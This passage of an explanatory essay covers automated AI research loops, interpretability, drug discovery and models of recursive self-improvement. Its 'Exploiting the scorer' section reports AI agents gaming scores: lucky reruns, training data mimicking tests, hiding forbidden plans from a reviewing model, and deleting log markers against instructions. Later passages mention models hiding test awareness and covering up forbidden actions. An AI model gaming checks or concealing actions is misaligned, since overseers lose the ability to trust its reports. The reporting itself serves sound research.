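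Fortune (2026) reported that some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning that large companies have used for years. The loop is much the same. The main difference is that older systems mostly chose among settings an engineer had listed, while a language model can write new code and read about what went wrong.

People had been competing at very similar work since 2024, in the NanoGPT speedruns. They edit a training script so that a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 reaches a fixed error as fast as possible on eight chips. In about a year they cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. In 2025 Bingchen Zhao and colleagues turned the contest into a test for AI agents, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. They gave each agent the script for one record and asked it to match the next, for 19 records. Without hints, the agents recovered at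 most about a fifth of people's speedup, and even with detailed descriptions of the answer they recovered less than half. The models behind those agents are now old, and nine months later autoresearch was finding improvements that nobody had described to it.

Gundlach suspected that some speedrun tricks work only at the size used in the contest. But at least one important method, Muon, also worked at a much larger size. Muon is a way of updating weights that first became known through the speedruns, and Moonshot later used it to help train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. A person, rather than an automated search, had proposed Muon.

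### AI agents as alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the loop to bad behaviour in language models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including sycophancy, deception and leaking private information. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model and posted the result for the other agents to see.

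On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

If the original model scored 0.4 and the new one 0.7, the method closed half of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. Because a geometric mean multiplies the fractions together, a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

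For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The human ideas came from 28 people with experience in the field and covered seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people were paid $150.

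That comparison favors the agents, because the people each submitted a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that it isn't a direct comparison. It does show that a computer can easily try many plausible ideas.

The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The check on general ability allowed these declines because it rejected only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one decline could be chance, but it is unlikely that all ten were. Dairy breeders made a similar mistake when they selected cows for milk yield and let fertility decline.

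Chen and colleagues also tried a case closer to self-improvement, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The search and the final score used the same auditing tool, so the result might be worse with a different one.

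In an earlier Anthropic experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 meant doing as well as training on the correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Google reports a similar speedup for its tiling rule, which took AlphaEvolve days instead of the months engineers had needed. In each case somebody had already chosen a number to measure success, so these figures probably overstate how much faster a whole laboratory can work.

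### Exploiting the scorer

An automated search loop keeps any change that raises the score, including changes that don't accomplish the intended task. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and decided that repeating the run was rational. Ten cases involved training data that copied the format of the tests, and in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed its code. Some cases involved more than one of these tactics. Only one cheating method ranked among the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

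This fairly low rate depended on precautions. The agents never saw the test questions, a second model read every program before it ran, and the agents couldn't rewrite their papers afterwards. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might cheat more successfully.

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. The scoring code checked the logs for special markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, even though it had been instructed not to.

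Even when no agent cheats, an automated search can select a method because it got a lucky score. If 100 methods are equally good and scores typically vary by three points from run to run, the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, which looks like a gain of more than seven points. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in systems that design workflows for solving competition mathematics. The systems tested each workflow only a few times, and the workflows they picked did worse on new problems than asking a model for several answers and taking the most common one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 30 points on SWE-bench is much too large to explain this way, but many published gains are smaller.

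A real gain can also be too narrow. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single test, the results didn't generalise, so they used several tests and hid another. It also takes work to find out afterwards what the agents did. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of changes. Researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression, and the agents sometimes cheated brazenly in ways that were hard to predict.

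### Are the proposals blind?

Language models' proposals can draw on relevant knowledge, whereas a cosmic ray that alters a cow's DNA carries no information about milk. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, a model suggests replacing the Adam optimiser in a small image classifier with a variant, AdamW, describing AdamW as generally better, especially with a technique called weight decay. This is ordinary engineering advice that would have appeared many times in the model's training text. AlphaEvolve performed worse when it used only a small language model or when its instructions contained no background on the problem.

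Chen and colleagues' agents also relied heavily on existing work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the approach of one earlier paper. In single runs, removing the survey of past research cut the share of the gap the agents closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Starting agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference, perhaps because the agents already had access to most of what the researchers knew.

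"Improvement without understanding" describes these systems only if "understanding" means mechanistic understanding. The agents mostly don't know what the weights do, but they know a great deal about methods, including which changes have helped before and in what circumstances, and they test their guesses to find out which are right this time. Occasionally they also use knowledge of the mechanism. For example, some of the methods for resisting jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests) edited a pattern inside the model that earlier researchers had linked to refusing.

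Language models can suggest good changes to a training script because people have published thousands of papers and programs showing what works. There would be no such literature about editing ems, which weakens the case that somebody could improve an em the same way. Neuroscience would offer some hints about drugs or the roles of brain regions, but the first proposals would be much closer to blind guesses. An em also has no training script to edit. Still, later proposals could draw on a record of the first 100,000 edits and their effects, even if nobody could explain why any of the edits worked.

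### Judgement without a scorer

Researchers also have to decide which projects are worth doing, and no program can quickly score that decision. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge AI safety research proposals. They collected 92 pairs of proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences after discussing their disagreements. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is only about two standard errors above chance.

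The *TASTE* test has weaknesses. A commenter on the forum post about it calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The researchers' preferences might also be wrong, since nobody carried out the projects to see which were more useful. *TastyBench* instead tested whether models could predict how quickly papers gain citations, and also found that leading models did badly. It cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of good research too.

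Poor judgement matters more on questions where nobody can check the answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research on such questions could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Good judgment about which ideas to try also matters more when experiments are expensive. An agent that can test an idea in half an hour on one chip doesn't need much judgment, because it can try 150 ideas and keep the best. A company planning its next very large training run can't do that, so it has to choose among ideas tested only on small models.

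## What understanding has contributed to progress

Deep learning has advanced through understanding as well as trial and error. In at least three cases, people worked out why networks behaved in a certain way and used the explanation to build better or cheaper ones. Two of these explanations were mechanistic, meaning they concerned what particular parts of a trained network do. The third concerned the training recipe, and it helps people choose settings for a training run that is too expensive to repeat.

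### Settings that transfer to larger models

A learning rate that suits a small network can ruin the training of one with wider layers. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which introduced a practical remedy, reports that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier changed about tenfold as the width of its layers grew from 256 units to 8,192.

At the start of training the weights are random, so when a unit adds up its weighted inputs, positive and negative terms mostly cancel. But a training step moves the weights in directions that match the inputs, so the changes add up. Suppose every input is 1 and one step raises every weight by 0.001. The total rises by 0.256 in a layer of width 256, and by about 8.2 in one of width 8,192. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would prevent these large jumps in wide layers, but the weights that represent individual tokens would hardly learn,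 because their updates don't grow with width.

The remedy, called maximal update parametrization or μP, uses a separate scaling rule for each type of weight. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, it divides the learning rate by the model's width for the hidden and output layers and keeps it unchanged for the input layer. It also initialises the output weights at smaller values and scales attention differently. Engineers can then tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one.

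Using μP, the researchers tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model, which did about as well overall as the original GPT-3 with 13 billion weights. Its loss was 1.98, against 2.03 when they retrained the 6.7-billion-weight model with its old settings, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair because the new model also used more precise arithmetic and a different way of representing the positions of tokens. Their test on BERT-large, an older language model, was fairer. Its loss fell from 1.731 to 1.683 with settings tuned entirely on a model with 13 million weights. When they copied the small model's settings without μP, training failed.

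Other developers adopted the method. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that used versions of it, and notes that the configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that model did too. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) reports that an image generator trained 2.9 times as fast with a learning rate transferred this way.

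μP comes from understanding the recipe. It explains how the size of a network's signals depends on width, but not what any unit does. Even this explanation has a gap, which *Tensor Programs V* acknowledges. The best learning rate stops changing at a fairly small width, while the network's performance keeps improving well beyond it. The method would be useless otherwise, and nobody could say why it should be so.

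The theory also seems to hold only at the start of training. Kosson and colleagues measured how weight updates aligned with inputs in Llama-style models, and found that width soon stopped affecting this alignment. After that, μP's lower learning rates should have made wide networks learn too slowly. They didn't, because engineers also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and the variant that worked best happened to cancel μP's adjustment. Kosson and colleagues concluded that μP acts mainly as a warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training, and they could largely replace it with a stronger warmup.

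An empirical regularity may now do the job better. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with 550 million to 3 billion weights and fitted a formula for the best learning rate:

η = 38.4588 × N^−0.2219 × D^−0.3509

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens of text. Doubling the weights lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the text lowers it by about 22%. Zhou and colleagues then trained two models with 4 billion weights, one with the formula's learning rate and one with settings transferred by μP. The first scored 43.5% on MMLU and the second 42.2%. The formula's learning rate also gave better results at 12 billion weights. They think μP matters less now because many models include QK-Norm, a component that keeps attention scores from growing. When they removed it from the attention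 calculation, the growth that μP was meant to prevent came back.

Engineers still use μP, with corrections. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses it to choose a learning rate across widths but adds a separate rule that lowers the rate for longer runs. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings transferred by μP did poorly on a much deeper image model. This fits the theory, which covers only width.

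### Induction heads

If "Mrs Abernathy" appears once in a text, a language model can usually complete a later "Mrs" with "Abernathy", even if the name never appeared in its training data. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic traced this ability to pairs of attention heads, units within a layer that each separately move information between tokens. An early head labels each token with the one before it, so "Abernathy" gets the label "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, a later head, called an induction head, finds the token with that label, "Abernathy", and copies it.

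Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text. Their evidence that the heads cause this improvement was strong for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the finding to improve a rival to attention. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state-space model carries a memory of fixed size through the text, which takes less computation, but these models were worse at predicting language. Fu and colleagues gave small versions two tests. In the induction test, the model had to repeat the token that had followed a special marker earlier. In the recall test, it saw several pairs of tokens, then one member of a pair, and had to supply the other.

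Two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, with the missing abilities. One memory holds the last few tokens, which lets the layer notice that the marker has just gone by. A second memory stores the next token for the rest of the text. Multiplying the signals together lets the layer compare tokens. They then trained larger models on web text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is undecided between, so lower is better:

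| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity on web text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed nearly nine tenths of the gap between Gated State Spaces and attention. A hybrid of H3 and two ordinary attention layers reached 19.6, beating the pure transformer. But only a little of that result was due to H3, because Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8.

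Later designers kept using such tests. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, from 2023, selects what to keep in its memory, and after training on induction sequences of 256 tokens it could solve sequences of a million. In a 2024 NVIDIA comparison of models with 8 billion weights, a hybrid of mostly Mamba-style and MLP layers with a few attention layers beat a transformer by an average of 2.65 points across 12 tests. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use three layers that need less compute for every layer of full attention.

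This is a good example of mechanistic understanding leading to a better design. Researchers knew what a part did in one kind of network, found that another kind couldn't do the same thing, and added a part that could. They still had to train the new model to find out whether doing well on toy sequences would help with real text.

### Attention sinks

An attention head divides 100% of its attention among the tokens available to it, even when none of them is useful. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it was, and called this an attention sink. The first token is available to every later one, so it is a convenient place for attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

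This explained a puzzling failure. Engineers had tried to save memory on long texts by keeping only the most recent tokens, but the model broke down as soon as the first token was dropped. With the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. When Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the original tokens' meaning hardly mattered.

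The fix needed no retraining, and models remained stable across four million tokens. It was up to 22 times as fast as recalculating the recent text for each new token. But it didn't let a model use text that had dropped out of its memory.

OpenAI built a related fix into gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. Normally, a token with score *s* gets a share of attention equal to e^*s* divided by the sum of e^*s* over all tokens. In gpt-oss, each head adds a learned term to that sum, so the shares can total less than 100% and the head can ignore every token. OpenAI did not publish measurements of how much this helped.

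Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba found another solution largely by trial, testing about 30 ways of adding gates to attention. A gate multiplies a signal by a learned number between 0 and 1. The best version cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion weights, it lowered perplexity by more than 0.2 and raised the MMLU score by about two points. Alibaba used it in Qwen3-Next. After the researchers had found the gate, knowing about sinks helped them explain why it worked.

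### Interpretability during training

Researchers have recently started using interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, to guide training. They have mostly used it to prevent bad behaviour. In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues tried it on the emergent misalignment that comes from training on insecure code. They found patterns of internal activity linked to unwanted concepts and blocked them during fine-tuning. The models still learned the coding task, but gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers.

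Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to steer training this way more generally, without writing networks by hand. Its early example is reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. In 2026 its researchers used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to spot claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT that were probably false, then rewarded the model for correcting them. The model became 58% less likely to hallucinate in tests with the probes still running alongside it.

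These results make models more reliable, but it is much harder to find published cases where interpretability made a leading model better at mathematics or programming.

### Advances without an explanation

In 2020 Noam Shazeer, at Google, tried several new formulas for the MLP step of a transformer. One of them, SwiGLU, lowered the model's error from 1.677 to 1.636 with about the same number of weights and the same computation. Shazeer offered no explanation for the formulas' success, which he attributed, "as all else, to divine benevolence". SwiGLU became a standard part of large language models. It uses a function called Swish, which had done well in an automated search at Google in 2017, although others had proposed it earlier.

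Sometimes a method works even though the explanation for it is wrong. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales the numbers inside a network during training. It let one image classifier reach the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy thought it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise that made the distributions unstable again, and the networks still trained about as well as they did without the noise.

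Scaling laws have also produced large gains without explaining any mechanism, as when Chinchilla beat a model four times its size. The most valuable idea may have come from studying an architecture, without examining the inside of a trained network. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that translation networks struggled with long sentences because they had to encode each sentence as a single fixed-length list of numbers. They let the network use information from all the words instead, which was an early form of attention. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the later move to transformers, which rely on attention, improved efficiency by a factor of 352. None of the mechanistic discoveries has a measured gain close to that.

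### Where interpretability stands

Neural networks may be less tangled than most researchers thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative activity of a neuron, which is a single unit in the network. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

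The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata describes this as growth into related territory and counts it as one job with an offshoot. The essay is informal and calls its main claim a working hypothesis.

Cammarata also found that better engineering had made networks easier to understand. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, made sense to researchers. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that people had since developed to help deep networks learn. After retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

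Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly, and Tigges and colleagues argue that the weak activity matters little, since removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But by the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 2.9% rise in Chinchilla's own loss would undo more than a fivefold increase in training computation. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a great deal of ability depends on weak signals that are harder to describe.

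*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron promotes the name "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but the two rarely come up together. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

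This knowledge already has some uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons can be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training, and that they help auditors find hidden behaviour. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Such findings need careful controls. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that several popular methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Predicting how a neuron will behave on new text, as Tigges and colleagues did, is better evidence of understanding than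 a plausible explanation.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities partly because networks are difficult to explain completely, but Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may miss bad behaviour if they read only what a model writes. The team also has to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

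Translating a model's internal activity into words has been more successful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one copy of a language model describes the activity and a second copy tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented a situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this kind, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

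### How people find new drugs

The human body is also an opaque system, and medicine has a longer record of improving it, both with and without knowing the mechanism. Some researchers start from a target, usually a protein they believe is important in a disease, and look for a drug that acts on it. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug, came from this approach. Others give compounds to cells or animals and look for a useful effect. Ezetimibe lowered cholesterol in hamsters, and doctors were prescribing it before researchers identified its target.

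In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony counted the drugs that American regulators approved between 1999 and 2008. They found 50 small-molecule drugs that were first in class, meaning they worked in a new way. Researchers had discovered 28 of these by observing effects and 17 by starting from a target. The other five were versions of natural substances. For later drugs that worked in a familiar way, starting from a target was much more common.

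Jörg Eder and colleagues got a different result in 2014. They counted 113 first-in-class drugs approved between 1999 and 2013, and attributed 78 to work that began with a known target and 33 to work that began without one.

The counts differ partly because Eder and colleagues included biologics, such as antibodies, in their main total. The 78 drugs they credited to a target include 33 biologics, and without those the count is 45 to 33. They also covered five more years of approvals. Drug development often takes more than a decade, so many drugs from the target-based programmes of the 1990s would have arrived too late for the earlier count.

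Eder and colleagues reserved the term "phenotypic screening" for testing many compounds without a target in mind, and credited it with only eight drugs. The other 25 began with compounds whose effects people already knew something about. Swinney and Anthony used a broader category, so their count of 28 drugs isn't directly comparable to Eder and colleagues' eight.

Neither count shows which approach is more productive, because both include only the successes. Researchers might have found fewer drugs by one method because they tried it less often. Starting from a target also doesn't mean understanding the body. Companies still have to test each drug on patients, and many drugs that act on their target as intended don't help.

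## How fast the improvement loop can run

A system that researches its own design can speed up its progress, but only if each improvement enlarges the research workforce faster than the next improvement gets harder to find.

### Shulman's model

In 2008 Carl Shulman described this race in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, as part of his debate with Hanson. He imagined a project that could run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's wage. The project would then make copies instead of hiring people, so its size would depend on how much hardware it could get. The model has three quantities:

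- *s* is the stock of knowledge, measured as the number of researcher-years the project has spent on improving ems.
- *h* is the amount of computing hardware, which stays fixed in the short run.
- *e* is efficiency, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

At any moment *h* × *e* researchers are at work, so *s* grows by *he* a year. Shulman gave no formula for how *e* depends on *s*, and one reader asked whether somebody could explain the argument with equations. The simplest choice is to make *e* proportional to *s*^*r*, where *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research:

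d*s*/d*t* = *he*, with *e* = *ks*^*r*

Here *k* is a constant. The equations take three steps to solve:

1. For *e* to double, *s* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. The time needed to get from one value of *s* to another is the integral of d*s*/(*hks*^*r*). Unless *r* is exactly 1, this is proportional to the change in *s*^(1−*r*).
3. Each doubling of *e* multiplies *s*^(1−*r*) by 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the last.

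Progress therefore slows down if *r* is below 1, is steady if *r* is 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.35 years | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 years | 0.35 years | 6.3 years |

If *r* stayed at 1.2, the time needed to double efficiency would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 9.2 years. Efficiency can't be infinite, so *r* would have to fall before then.

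Shulman thought that a tenfold increase in hardware could turn steady progress into an explosion. In this version of the model, ten times the hardware makes every doubling ten times as fast, but it doesn't change whether each one takes longer than the last. But the extra speed can matter more than the value of *r*. Suppose the project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge, and a government lends it enough hardware to run a million ems. With *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet the first takes about four days and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take a little over seven months.

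The calculation assumes that a million ems can learn in four days what a thousand people would learn in 17 years. That seems doubtful if many of the experiments have to happen one after another, although very fast ems would have less trouble with this than people.

The amount of hardware also grows. If it grows at a steady rate and *r* is below 1, efficiency eventually grows *r*/(1−*r*) times as fast as the hardware. The world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, with *r* at 0.7, efficiency would eventually double every three months. So a loop with *r* below 1 can keep improving efficiency as long as somebody keeps adding hardware.

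### Where opacity enters

Opacity lowers *r* only if it multiplies the research needed for each improvement by a factor that grows as the system improves. Suppose people who don't understand ems always have to do ten times as much research for each improvement as people who do. Every doubling then takes ten times as long, but if each doubling would have been shorter than the last, it still is.

This could happen if the useful changes get smaller. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tests, and producing the same overall improvement takes twice as many of those gains, so the amount of testing rises eightfold. If gains halved in size every time efficiency doubled, each doubling would need eight times as much research as the last. With a workforce only twice as large, it would take four times as long, which corresponds to an *r* of one third.

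By contrast, if good changes stayed as large and as common, each doubling would need the same amount of testing and would take half as long as the last. Both cases involve the same blind search and differ in how fast good changes run out. Hanson's premise that a mind consists of many parts making small contributions doesn't settle which case applies, because gains could all be small without getting smaller.

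### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can measure *r* for ems, but there are estimates for AI software. If progress is steady, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, while the intervals for the other two fields include values well below 1.

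*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the average of these estimates would mean if AI systems did all the research. Each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. The doubling time is now about 4.5 months, so progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months.

That calculation depends on an oddly high value for λ, the exponent for how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at once. The average for λ was 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would make discoveries come 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues themselves expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work, which would make λ less than 1. The formula's other exponent, β, is for how quickly ideas get harder to find and averaged 1.01. The ratio λ/β is *r*. Keeping the same *r*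 but setting λ to 1, as in Shulman's model, lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

The data have bigger problems. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that came from elsewhere. For example, transformers use a shortcut between layers that was heavily inspired by computer vision. If research effort in the uncounted fields grew more slowly than in the counted one, the true *r* is higher than the estimate. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume that the rate was constant.

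The computation used for training grew very fast during the same years. Some of the gains attributed to research in the estimates may have been possible only because of this growth, as with the switch to transformers, which helped large models far more than small ones. If so, *r* would be lower with less new hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training, so the true value could be higher.

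Other methods give lower numbers. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by the growth of OpenAI's staff and computation, which gave an *r* of about 0.96. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) took both software efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, which makes *r* exactly 1. This figure is very rough because they didn't know how companies divide their research spending. Overall, the evidence is compatible with either accelerating or slowing progress.

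### Researchers need experiments

All these estimates come from a period when companies were adding researchers and chips together. Automation would add researchers much faster than chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough computation to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI system uses roughly half a million tokens to do a researcher's daily work, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computation than today's. But they would all have to share the chips that a few thousand people now use for experiments.

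Ho and Whitfill estimate that computation accounts for about two thirds of research effort at a leading company. Under the common Cobb–Douglas formula, effort would then be proportional to computation^(2/3) × labour^(1/3), so a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips would get only ten times as much done. This cuts every estimate of *r* to a third of its value, which puts them all below 1. With the averages that Chan and colleagues used, each doubling would take 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time.

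How much a shortage of chips slows progress depends on how easily researchers can make do with less computation, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for the shortage, but if it is below 1, progress can't exceed a maximum speed, which it approaches as researchers are added.

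Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much computation each company used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace employees with computation, or the reverse, should switch heavily to whichever gets cheaper. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that researchers can replace computation quite easily.

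They then counted experiments instead of computation. A company that trains ever larger models needs ever larger experiments to find out what works at that size, so each experiment gets more expensive even though chips get cheaper. This change brought the estimate of σ to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

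The data can't show which version is right. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of the computation used for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is supposed to be measured in the second version. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

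A few months earlier, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had replied to the general argument. Critics had pointed out that σ is about 0.7 in American manufacturing, and suggested that AI research might be similar. Forethought used a standard formula to calculate the maximum speed of software progress for different values, with the number of chips fixed and labour and computation weighted equally. The same formula also gives the speed with a thousand times as many researchers:

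| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the researchers | Maximum speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |

Forethought thinks the low limits are implausible. If AI companies had trillions of brilliant researchers today, it expects they would speed up progress more than tenfold by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every part of the code. It guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1, which means a bottleneck would have little effect at first but might become severe later. Even within this range, the speed with a thousand times as many researchers varies by a factor of three.

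It also points out that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. This is true for experiments at a fixed level of ability, but not if the experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, because better algorithms make both more efficient. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for ten years, so companies can run fewer experiments near that size, yet progress hasn't slowed. That is decent evidence against a severe bottleneck, but the companies were also hiring quickly, which may have hidden a milder one.

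Small experiments may be a poor substitute for large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computation to find and check. Forethought estimated a 10–40% chance that, despite this bottleneck, software could improve by a factor of at least 100,000 within a year without new hardware.

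### How much faster researchers would help

In 2026 people inside and outside the AI companies started arguing about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall speed of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the speedup it was seeing. Its staff had reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which suggests a factor of around 40. Redwood Research disagreed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guessed five. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, guessed about 3.5.

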